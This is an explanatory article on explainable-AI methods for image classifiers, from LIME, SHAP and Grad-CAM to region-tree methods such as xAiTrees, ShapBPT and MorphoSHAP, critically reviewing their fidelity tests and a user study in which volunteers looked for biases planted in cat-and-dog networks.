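# Adding trees and concepts to feature attributions, and whether the combination helps people see a model's biases

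## What attributions show, and what trees, concepts and counterfactuals add

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A neural network that grades loan applications uses a great many learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it turned an applicant down. The usual remedy is an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input (a pixel, a region, a word, a column of a table) influenced the output. For an image, software displays the scores as a heatmap of highlighted pixels or regions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that researchers used attributions more than any other type.

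A hybrid explanation combines an attribution with a tree, a set of concepts that people can name, or a statement of what would have changed the output. One hope is that non-experts (people without training in machine learning) could use these combinations to say what a biased model relied on.

### Scoring the parts of an input

Suppose that a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and that the bank lends at 0.60 or above. The average applicant gets 0.70. One applicant gets 0.40, and an attribution method divides up the missing 0.30 (all the numbers are invented):

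| Part of the input | Score |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.05 |
| Existing debts | −0.15 |
| Short time in current job | −0.15 |
| Postcode | −0.05 |

Debts and the short time in the job made up most of what counted against the applicant. The scores describe only the model, and the table doesn't show whether debts really make people default.

The oldest way to get such scores is occlusion, which means removing part of the input and seeing how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label.

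LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes many parts of an image at once. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original and keeping only a limited number of patches. The weights in this sum are the attribution. The sum is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. It is a local surrogate because it holds only near one input, whereas a global surrogate imitates the model everywhere. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits on LIME's fidelity. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express that, and if the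 model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's details one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected output. That amount can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only this one meets three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computing time, so in practice software estimates them.

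Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input value changes. The gradient at the input itself can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there even though the feature raised it earlier on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input and add up the gradients on the way. For a model *F*, an input *x* and a baseline *x′*, the score of part *i* is

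$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the scores sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well enough.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks (CNNs), image models that scan a picture with learned filters. In the last scanning layer, each filter produces a coarse grid showing where in the image it responded. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and discards the negative values. For two networks in the paper, the resulting map has only 14 by 14 cells.

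These methods can give different results for the same model without any of them being in error. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, while the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP splits it evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

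### What the scores leave out

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which of their properties mattered, because colour, texture and shape all occupy the same pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but does not show why the network predicted that kind of cat. Their sharper variant helps by highlighting stripes and pointed ears, though the viewer still has to name those features. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe this as a gap between where a model "looks" and what it "sees". Concepts are meant to fill this gap.

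A heatmap also covers only one input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat heatmaps, one with brighter ears than the other, and asks how important ears are to the class "cat". To answer, the viewer has to inspect many heatmaps and generalise from them. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure reduces the work by picking a small, varied set of explained examples, but the viewer still has to generalise. Methods that score concepts over a whole class, or fit a surrogate to the whole model, aim to do this for the viewer.

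Feature attributions can also hide how features act together. Sundararajan and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic of the network. In version A of the loan model, high debts lower the estimate by 0.15 and a short time in the job lowers it by another 0.15. In version B, neither has any effect alone, but together they lower it by 0.30. With the average applicant as the starting point, SHAP gives each feature −0.15 in both versions. In version B, this is because the feature added second gets the whole −0.30, and SHAP averages over both orders. If the applicant brings the debts down to the average, version A gives 0.55 and the bank still refuses, while version B gives 0.70 and the bank lends. A decision tree or a counterfactual would show this difference, but the SHAP scores are the same for both models.

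### Two things called a tree

The word "tree" has two meanings in this literature. One is a region tree, a hierarchy of image regions that contains no decisions. Small regions merge with similar neighbours into larger ones until a single region covers the whole image, so an ear might become part of a head, and the head part of a body. Using a region tree avoids having to fix the patch size in advance. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) point out in *Reasoning with trees* that people find small regions hard to interpret, while large ones can miss detail. Their method, xAiTrees, therefore builds heatmaps on a region tree.

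A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant's debts are above average and, if so, whether the applicant has spent less than a year in the job. For version B of the loan model, such a tree would put the whole penalty at the end of the branch where both answers are yes, which is the information that the scores lose. *LIMEtree* (2020) introduced a method of the same name that replaces a list of weights with a decision tree.

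Region trees and decision trees are easy to confuse, especially since decision trees can also be about parts of images. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) explains an image network with a decision tree over object parts, ordered from coarse to fine, and a region tree could be described the same way. But someone reading a decision tree has to follow its tests, while someone shown the product of a region tree sees a heatmap and doesn't have to follow any branches, so evidence that people understand one is not evidence that they understand the other.

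### Concepts, supplied and discovered

Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "stripes" or "on a cushion". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores images for "doctor". People want to know whether the concept "woman" affected the model's score, but attribution scores for individual pixels do not show this.

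Kim and colleagues built TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to test whether a concept, such as stripes, matters to a trained network's output, such as its score for "zebra". An analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations (the internal values) at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction at right angles to its boundary represents "striped". For each zebra photograph, TCAV checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which it would, however small the increase, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8.

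Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The network does not need to have been trained with a label for stripes. Some of their concepts came from just 30 images found with a search engine, so people who are not specialists could use the method. But someone has to think of a concept before collecting pictures of it, so the method will miss anything a model relies on that nobody suspects.

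ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) removes that dependence. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) take 50 images of a class, cut each into segments at three sizes, and group the segments that produce similar activations. They then discard outliers and give each group a TCAV score. For a widely used network, the most important group for "basketball" consisted of players' jerseys, not the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48. Someone using single heatmaps would have to look through many of them to find this pattern across the class.

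However, ACE returns each concept as a bundle of image patches without a name. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe such bundles in one word, and on average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. For one bundle, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". That is decent agreement, but someone looking for a bias may need to know whether the bundle represents people or faces. Grobrügge and colleagues also object that ACE has to resize and pad the patches before the network can process them, and that this distorts the network's predictions.

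### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed input, or a description of the change, that would alter the model's output. "With average debts, you would have got the loan" is true under version B and false under version A. For images, a counterfactual can be an altered photograph that the model classifies differently. Counterfactuals account for interactions between features because someone has run the model on the changed input. But a counterfactual reports only one change that works, so the applicant doesn't learn what other changes would also have worked and may mistake this one for the whole reason.

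Some researchers derive counterfactuals from attributions. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, to find which factors work for or against a classification. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, but it is still a heatmap, which shows where a change would matter without showing the changed image.

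### Bias, and what counts as finding it

Bias here means a model's reliance on something that should not decide the output, such as a background object or a person's sex. The reliance is often indirect, through other inputs that correlate with it. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hiring model that still disadvantaged women after its developers removed sex from the inputs, because it scored graduates of women's colleges lower.

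Detection means noticing that a model relies on the wrong thing, and identification means naming that thing. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on their test images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which was enough for detection, but the researchers had to infer that the network was using sex. They had other evidence for this: the network classified several female doctors as nurses, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, retrained the network, and got 90% accuracy on a more balanced test. A non-expert who sees only the heatmap doesn't know the pattern of errors or the proportions of men and women in the training pictures.

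User studies measure several other things, and looking at a single model is the best way to tell them apart. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

| Outcome | What a study would ask about the wolf model |
|---|---|
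| Detection | Does it rely on something other than the animal? |
| Identification | What does it rely on? |
| Predicting the output | What will it answer for this husky in snow? |
| Perceived bias | How biased does it seem to you? |
| Ease | How easy was the explanation to understand? |
| Trust | Would you rely on this model? |

Only the second question requires the answer "snow". A participant might get the third right by comparing the new picture with earlier ones, without putting the rule into words. The last three ask for opinions, which can be wrong. Rong and colleagues report that people's perceived understanding of a model often differs from their actual understanding. In the studies they reviewed, explanations improved perceived understanding but had mixed effects on actual understanding. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim's group in which people who saw identical attributions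 confidently drew contradictory conclusions. A false explanation can also please people more than the true one. Gomes and colleagues imagine a faulty car that stops whenever it rains, and a passenger who would be happier to hear that it had stopped for a red light.

Trust is also a difficult measure to interpret, because whether it should rise or fall depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the wolf model's predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. That was a good result for this model, but a study that defined success as rising trust would have counted it as a failure.

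The same experiment shows why a study needs an input-output baseline, a condition in which people see only the inputs and the model's outputs. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow as something the model might be using, but 12 had already mentioned it before they saw any explanation, since a husky in snow labelled "wolf" is a strong hint. The gain is 13 students, and LIME may account for only part of it, because the students were looking at the same ten pictures for the second time and no separate group did so without LIME. All of the students had also taken at least one graduate course in machine learning.

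Ribeiro and colleagues did test non-experts, but on a different task. They asked online workers to choose the better of two text classifiers, with 100 people in each condition. Most chose correctly, whether they used LIME or a cruder attribution method. No group worked from the texts and outputs alone, so the experiment can rank the two methods but cannot measure how much either one improved people's choices.

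## xAiTrees, which builds heatmaps on a tree of image regions

xAiTrees joins an attribution to a region tree. Where LIME works with one fixed set of patches, xAiTrees scores regions of many sizes, from an eye to the whole animal, and combines the results in one heatmap. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues developed it in 2024 for convolutional networks, partly to help people notice a model's biases.

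In one of their examples, a network labelled a photograph of a cat "dishwasher". LIME's heatmap highlighted the cat, which can hardly be the reason for that label. The xAiTrees heatmap left out the cat and highlighted a sink, and at the strictest setting only the cat's dish remained.

### From a picture to a region tree

The method builds its region tree upwards from single pixels, merging regions in an order that depends on a guiding map. If this is a map of the edges in the picture, the regions follow outlines that people also see. The method can also use an attribution map, such as one from Integrated Gradients, to group pixels by their influence on the model, whether or not they share a visible outline. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues call trees built from edges "human-based" and trees built from attributions "model-based". People recognise the regions of an edge tree more easily, but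 the network may not divide the picture the same way.

The analyst also sets a minimum region size, between 200 and 500 pixels for photographs about 224 pixels wide. With a minimum of 500, a photograph has at most about 100 regions of the smallest size and about 200 in the whole tree. xAiTrees then covers each region in turn, runs the network again, and records how much the output changed.

### Persistence, and the owner's eyes

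Two hundred scores are too many to show, and the highest-scoring regions tend to overlap. For example, an eye and the face around it often have similar effects. xAiTrees therefore finds peaks in the tree, which are regions that score higher than those directly above and below them, and measures how far each peak stands out, called its persistence.

Take a picture of a dog with its owner, which a network labels "dog", and a tree of five regions (the scores are invented):

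| Region | Lies directly inside | Change in output when covered |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | – | 2 |
| Dog's face | Whole picture | 6 |
| Dog's eyes | Dog's face | 8 |
| Owner's face | Whole picture | 1 |
| Owner's eyes | Owner's face | 7 |

Covering the whole picture can change the output less than covering part of it, because it removes the evidence against "dog" as well as the evidence for it.

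As a threshold falls from 8 to 1, each region appears when the threshold reaches its score. The dog's eyes appear at 8 and the owner's eyes at 7. Neither lies directly inside the other, so they form separate groups. The dog's face joins the dog's eyes at 6, and the whole picture joins them at 2. The owner's face appears at 1 and connects the two groups. When two groups meet, the one with the lower peak ends, so the owner's eyes last from 7 to 1 and have a persistence of 6. The dog's eyes last from 8 to the bottom of the scale and have a persistence of 7. If the whole picture and the owner's face had both scored 6, the groups would have met at 6, and the owner's eyes would have had a persistence of 1.

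Persistence filters out small bumps, but in this example it leaves two pairs of eyes with almost the same value. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues use such a picture to justify their last step, because a heatmap of persistence alone would highlight both pairs, although only the dog's should count towards "dog". xAiTrees therefore adds up persistence from the root of the tree to its leaves, so that a small region inherits importance from the larger regions that contain it. The dog's eyes receive 7 three times: once alone, once together with the dog's face, and once together with the whole picture. The owner's eyes stayed alone until the end and receive 6 once. Leaving out the equal amount that both pairs receive from the final group, which contains everything, the totals are 21 and 6, so the dog's eyes stand out. The analyst then chooses a cut-off, and the final image shows only the regions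 above it.

This reasoning assumes what Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues call "an ideal, unbiased model". If covering the owner's eyes changes the output by 7, the network does use them, and a person looking for a bias would want to know. The sum gives more weight to parts of larger regions that also matter, so it may understate the importance of a small, isolated detail, such as a photographer's watermark, even when the network relies on it.

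### Two ways to score a region

xAiTrees can measure the effect of covering a region in two ways. Plain occlusion compares the network's output for a class *c*, before its conversion to a probability, for the original picture *x* and the picture *x′* with the region covered:

$$\mathrm{Occ} = \left|\,\mathrm{out}_c(x) - \mathrm{out}_c(x')\,\right|$$

The alternative, CaOC, ranks the picture among other pictures of its class, from the highest output to the lowest, and counts how many places it moves:

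$$\mathrm{CaOC} = \left|\,\mathrm{rank}_c(x) - \mathrm{rank}_c(x')\,\right|$$

The two can disagree about which region matters most. Suppose a model outputs 6.0 for "cat" on a picture of a cat on a cushion with a dog toy beside it. Its outputs for nine other cat pictures are 9.5, 5.9, 5.8, 5.7, 5.6, 5.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0, so this picture ranks second of ten.

| Region covered | New output for "cat" | Plain occlusion | New rank | CaOC |
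|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion | 5.4 | 0.6 | 7th | 5 |
| Dog toy | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2nd | 0 |

The toy matters five times as much as the cushion under plain occlusion. Under CaOC, covering the cushion moves the picture past five others in the ranking, while covering the toy doesn't move it at all. The order can reverse like this only when covering one region raises the output and covering the other lowers it, because if both lower it, the larger drop can't produce the smaller change in rank. CaOC also depends on the comparison pictures. Without the five cats that scored between 5.5 and 5.9, the cushion would have scored 0 too.

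CaOC comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023). They argue that a change matters less if it moves the picture into a range where few other pictures lie. They used CaOC in a method called Ms-IV, which divides a picture into four squares, covers each one, keeps those whose covering moves the picture furthest, and repeats the process on smaller squares within them. xAiTrees replaces the squares with regions that can follow the shape of an object.

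CaOC stands for "Class-aware Order Correlation", but Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also list their CaOC heatmaps among "concept-aware" methods. That label fits the earlier work better, because there the researchers grouped a network's internal features into clusters, which they called concepts, and calculated CaOC for one cluster at a time with all other features set to zero. xAiTrees instead ranks pictures by the output of the whole network and does not name any concepts.

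### Reading the labels

The researchers combined these components in many ways and gave each version a compound name. The prefix gives the map that guided the merging, the middle gives the merging method, and the suffix gives the score. "IG" stands for Integrated Gradients and "BP" for Guided Backpropagation, another attribution method that uses gradients. A name without a prefix means that edges guided the merging. "Tree" means that a watershed algorithm merged the regions, starting from areas with weak edges and joining them across the weakest boundaries. "TreeB" means a binary partition tree, which is built by repeatedly merging two similar neighbours.

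| Label | Map that guides the merging | Merging algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Occ | Edges | Watershed | Plain occlusion |
| Tree-CaOC | Edges | Watershed | CaOC |
| IG-Tree-Occ | Integrated Gradients | Watershed | Plain occlusion |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | Integrated Gradients | Watershed | CaOC |
| BP-TreeB-Occ | Guided Backpropagation | Binary partition tree | Plain occlusion |

For cat and dog pictures, the minimum region size was 500 pixels for the watershed versions in this table and 200 pixels for BP-TreeB-Occ.

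### Do the highlighted regions matter to the network?

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested fidelity on VGG-16 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks from the 2010s that could each tell cats from dogs with about 98% accuracy. For 512 pictures, they covered the regions that each method had marked as important and counted how often the network changed its label. They then repeated the test with everything except those regions covered. If a heatmap is faithful, the label should change often in the first test and rarely in the second.

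| Method | Label changed, regions removed (VGG-16) | Same, ResNet18 | Label changed, only regions kept (VGG-16) | Same, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7% | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Tree-Occ | 31% | 35% | 17% | 23% |
| Tree-CaOC | 16% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| IG-Tree-Occ | 43% | 32% | 19% | 42% |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | 29% | 21% | 41% | 43% |
| BP-TreeB-Occ | 63% | 55% | 4% | 18% |

BP-TreeB-Occ did best on both tests by a wide margin. However, the 34 volunteers who looked for planted biases saw only heatmaps from the four watershed versions, so BP-TreeB-Occ's results are not evidence of those heatmaps' fidelity.

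Tree-CaOC did much worse. On VGG-16, covering its regions did not weaken the network's prediction at all in 36% of the pictures, compared with 10% for LIME. The test favours plain occlusion, because it measures the same kind of effect that the Occ versions use to choose their regions, while CaOC uses changes in rank. But this can't fully explain the result, since LIME doesn't use plain occlusion scores of single regions either.

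The researchers conclude that trees built from attributions generally give more faithful explanations than trees built from edges. Their results support this for Guided Backpropagation but are mixed for Integrated Gradients. IG-Tree-Occ beat Tree-Occ on VGG-16 when its regions were removed from the images, but not on ResNet18, and it did worse on both networks when only its regions were kept. With two classes, a network with no useful information left would still keep its label roughly half the time, so the 42% and 43% in the last column are close to what uninformative regions would produce.

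### How much of the picture did each method cover?

A method can do well on both tests just by marking more of the picture. For heatmaps with graded scores, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues covered the top 25% of scores. For LIME, which selects whole patches, they covered all the selected patches, so the covered areas were not equal. They also didn't compare the methods with random regions of the same size.

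This danger showed up on a second dataset, CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Covering Grad-CAM's regions changed 47% of ResNet18's labels, more than any version of xAiTrees in the main comparison, but the researchers found that in most of these cases Grad-CAM had marked almost the entire picture. Covering Tree-CaOC's regions changed only 11% of the labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 29% for LIME.

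To correct for area, they also divided the change in output by the number of covered pixels. On the cat and dog pictures, the average change per thousand pixels was:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Tree-Occ | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Tree-CaOC | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| BP-TreeB-Occ | 0.86 | 1.18 |

By this measure LIME beat both edge-based versions on both networks. Tree-Occ changed four to five times as many labels as LIME, but each pixel it covered had less than half the effect, so it probably covered much more of each picture. BP-TreeB-Occ was level with LIME on VGG-16 and more than three times as effective on ResNet18, where area alone cannot explain its lead. Its results also varied greatly between pictures. On VGG-16 the standard deviation was more than 18 times the average, so a few pictures may account for much of that average.

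The results also depend on the settings. The researchers tried 120 combinations of guiding map, merging algorithm, minimum size and score on each network. On VGG-16, the share of changed labels ranged from 7%, the same as LIME, to 64%. They presented BP-TreeB-Occ as part of their best-performing configuration, whereas LIME ran with its standard settings on these pictures. A fairer test would have tuned both methods on one set of pictures and compared them on another.

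The results for Ms-IV are another reason for caution, because a gap of a few percentage points in such tests can evidently disappear when researchers set them up again. In the 2023 paper, covering Ms-IV's regions changed 8% of VGG-16's labels on 512 cat and dog pictures, and covering LIME's changed 3%. In the 2024 comparison, with the same type of network and the same number of pictures, the figures were 6% for Ms-IV and 7% for LIME.

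These results are from 2024. Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman have since published the method in *Explaining with Trees* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), where they stress that it can work with various attribution methods. By then, other researchers had tried region trees on newer kinds of network.

### ShapBPT: sharing the credit between regions

Covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a network's output for "cat" is 10 if the cat's head or body is visible, and 0 if neither is. Covering only the head or only the body doesn't change the output, so xAiTrees would give each a plain occlusion score of 0. It would still detect the cat, because its tree also contains the merged region, and covering that lowers the output to 0.

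Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, deal with this by calculating an approximation of Shapley values on a binary partition tree. Suppose that a region *T* consists of two halves, *T*₁ and *T*₂, and that *Q* is the part of the picture already visible. The score of a pixel *i* in *T*₁ is then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

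The method scores each half once with the other half visible and once with the other half hidden, then averages the two scores. The cat's head adds 0 when the body is visible and 10 when the body is hidden, so the head gets 5, and so does the body. When the method reaches a region that it doesn't divide further, it shares the region's score equally among the region's pixels.

Exploring a balanced tree to depth *d* takes on the order of 4 to the power *d* runs of the network, so ShapBPT uses a fixed number of runs, such as 100 or 1,000, and keeps splitting whichever region has the highest total score. Standard SHAP software does the same with rectangles, repeatedly halving them, and may need many cuts before the pieces fit an animal's outline. ShapBPT's tree merges neighbours with similar colours and compact shapes, so it usually needs fewer cuts. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware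 Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also rejects rectangular grids, and it presents side-by-side heatmaps in which its segmentation follows objects more closely.

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on convolutional networks, an object detector and vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of square patches. One test used an artificial model whose output was the visible fraction of an object, so the correct heatmap was known. On that test, ShapBPT beat the rectangle-based method at every budget.

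Several of their other measures, however, compare the heatmap with the true outline of the object. If a network recognises a wolf by the snow, the correct heatmap highlights the snow and scores badly. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not rely on the object's outline, but argue that the comparison is fair because every method faces the same conditions. This defence is weak when the aim is to find biases, because a method that always outlined the animal would score best and hide the network's reliance on the snow.

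Their test with people measured preference. Twenty graduate students, all with a background in machine learning, each saw four pictures and ranked four heatmaps from most to least helpful. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP with rectangles in 6%. Only the difference between ShapBPT and SHAP with rectangles was statistically significant at the 5% level. Participants said they liked the crisp, clean look of ShapBPT's heatmaps. The study did not ask them what the network relied on.

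### MorphoSHAP: regions with names

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) adds a description to each region. Its tree contains connected patches brighter or darker than their surroundings, with holes filled in, so that any two shapes are either nested or separate. The method sorts the shapes into eight sizes and gives each shape a geometric name, such as "circle", "rectangle", "elongated" or "complex". It then estimates a Shapley value for each shape and can fill in a template to produce sentences such as "The prediction is mainly supported by a large complex structure". Because the names mean the same thing in every picture, it can also count which shapes support a whole class.

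MorphoSHAP's shape names are only partly reliable. On real traffic signs, whose shapes are fixed by law, it found and correctly named the shape in 74% of cases. The counts for whole classes also need care, because the paper's text puts rectangles at 46.2% of the leading shapes for street signs, while the accompanying table puts them at 10%.

Even a correct name may not help the reader much in identifying an object. "A large complex structure" could be snow, a cushion or a person, so the reader still has to look at the heatmap and recognise the object. Prabhakaran and colleagues also say that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture instead of clear shapes, and a prediction based on a background such as snow or grass could well depend on texture.

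To test fidelity, they restored the pieces of each picture from most to least important and recorded how quickly the network's confidence returned. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876 out of 1 and ShapBPT 0.792, averaged over three networks, one of them a vision transformer. But MorphoSHAP restored whole shapes while other methods restored pixels or segments, so this test doesn't compare equal areas either. MorphoSHAP's score also depended on the colour used for missing shapes. In a smaller test on two datasets, it was 0.875 with grey and 0.786 with black.

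The user study did make the areas equal. Forty-three people of varying expertise saw the part of a photograph that a method marked as most important, with the rest hidden, and chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". They then saw the whole picture with all four heatmaps and picked the clearest and most accurate explanation.

| Method | Guessed the object correctly | Chosen as best heatmap |
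|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |

Participants guessed slightly more often with Grad-CAM, yet they preferred MorphoSHAP by a factor of four, so their preferences are a poor guide to how much they learned from the heatmaps. They also decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

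The guessing task has the same weakness as comparing a heatmap with an object's outline. If a network recognises wolves by snow, a faithful method would reveal a patch of snow, and participants would be unlikely to guess "wolf". Prabhakaran and colleagues had suitable images for testing whether people can find a bias, because their automated tests included Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is misleadingly correlated with the type of bird. But they showed participants ordinary ImageNet photographs and did not ask them to find a bias.

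## The xAiTrees study, in which 34 volunteers looked for a planted bias

In the ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP studies, people said which heatmap they preferred or which object they could recognise. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested more directly whether heatmaps help people see a bias, using xAiTrees, which builds heatmaps on a tree of image regions. They trained three networks on pictures in which one kind of animal always appeared with the same extra object, then counted how many volunteers named that object after seeing the heatmaps. Volunteers did best with Tree-CaOC, which combines a tree built from edges with the ranking score CaOC. On average, about a third named the object after seeing its heatmaps, roughly twice as many as with LIME.

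### Three networks and their planted cues

All three networks were ResNet18 classifiers that told cats from dogs. The first learned from pictures of dogs and of cats on cushions, with no other cats. The second learned from cats and from dogs next to grids (presumably bars or wire fencing), and the third from dogs and from cats with humans. A network could therefore use the cushion, the grid or the human as a shortcut to the label. The researchers measured each network's accuracy on 5,109 ordinary pictures without this pattern:

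| Planted cue | Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary cats | Accuracy on ordinary dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion | 138 dogs, 69 cats on cushions | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Grid | 85 cats, 56 dogs with grids | 98.0% | 37.8% |
| Human | 161 dogs, 46 cats with humans | 81.0% | 86.3% |

A network does not necessarily use a cue planted in its training pictures. These three started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, so they had already learned a good deal about both animals. The first network recognised 85% of ordinary cats, but would have failed on most of them if it had needed a cushion to answer "cat". The third recognised 81%. The second called most ordinary dogs cats, as one would expect if it needed a grid to answer "dog". Unequal numbers of training pictures can also push a network towards the larger class, but the other two networks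 had a greater imbalance and did not fail in this way.

There is good evidence that the second network relied on its cue, but much less that the other two did. A cushion in the picture may still have made the first network more confident. Testing it on pictures of dogs on cushions, or of cats with the cushion painted out, would have settled this, but Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues report no such test. If the first network mostly used the cat, a volunteer who answered "the cat" was right about the network, but the study counted that answer as a failure.

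### What the volunteers saw and answered

The 34 volunteers lived in South America, Europe and Asia and came from the human, biological and exact sciences. Their knowledge of AI ranged from none to expert, and over half were non-experts.

Each question showed two rows of five pictures. The top row contained originals from the class with the planted cue, all of which the network had classified correctly. The bottom row showed the same pictures with one method's important regions highlighted. Volunteers had to say what the highlighted parts were. The form told them to look for parts that the pictures had in common, and to answer "Not identified" if most of the pictures shared none. The published form shows no other answer options, so it is unclear whether volunteers chose from a list or had to think of answers such as "cushion" themselves, which would be harder.

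The published wording contains no mention of bias and no question about whether the network relied on the wrong thing. The researchers counted an answer as identification if it named the cue, and as detection if it named either the cue or the background. All other answers fell under "Animal" or "Not identified". A volunteer could therefore score a detection by writing "background" without suspecting that anything was wrong. The form also described the highlighted parts as important for the class, so volunteers only had to recognise those parts and did not have to work out from the network's behaviour what it relied on.

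Volunteers judged ten methods: Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, plain occlusion with a small sliding square, LIME, Ms-IV, ACE and four versions of xAiTrees. To make ACE comparable with the others, the researchers drew its top five concepts onto the same five pictures, so the results don't show how well people would have done with ACE's usual bundles of patches.

### How often they named the cue

The figures are percentages of volunteers, and the last column averages identification over the three networks.

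| Method | Cushion: detection | Cushion: identification | Grid: detection | Grid: identification | Human: detection | Human: identification | Average identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 4 |
| Plain occlusion | 26.5 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 13 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 50.0 | 35.3 | 16 |
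| Ms-IV | 29.4 | 14.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 17 |
| ACE | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 44.1 | 11.8 | 5.9 | 17 |
| Tree-Occ | 20.5 | 2.9 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 12.1 | 18 |
| Tree-CaOC | 46.9 | 18.8 | 59.4 | 46.9 | 57.6 | 36.4 | 34 |
| IG-Tree-Occ | 15.2 | 0 | 40.7 | 31.3 | 51.5 | 18.2 | 17 |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | 0 | 0 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 22 |

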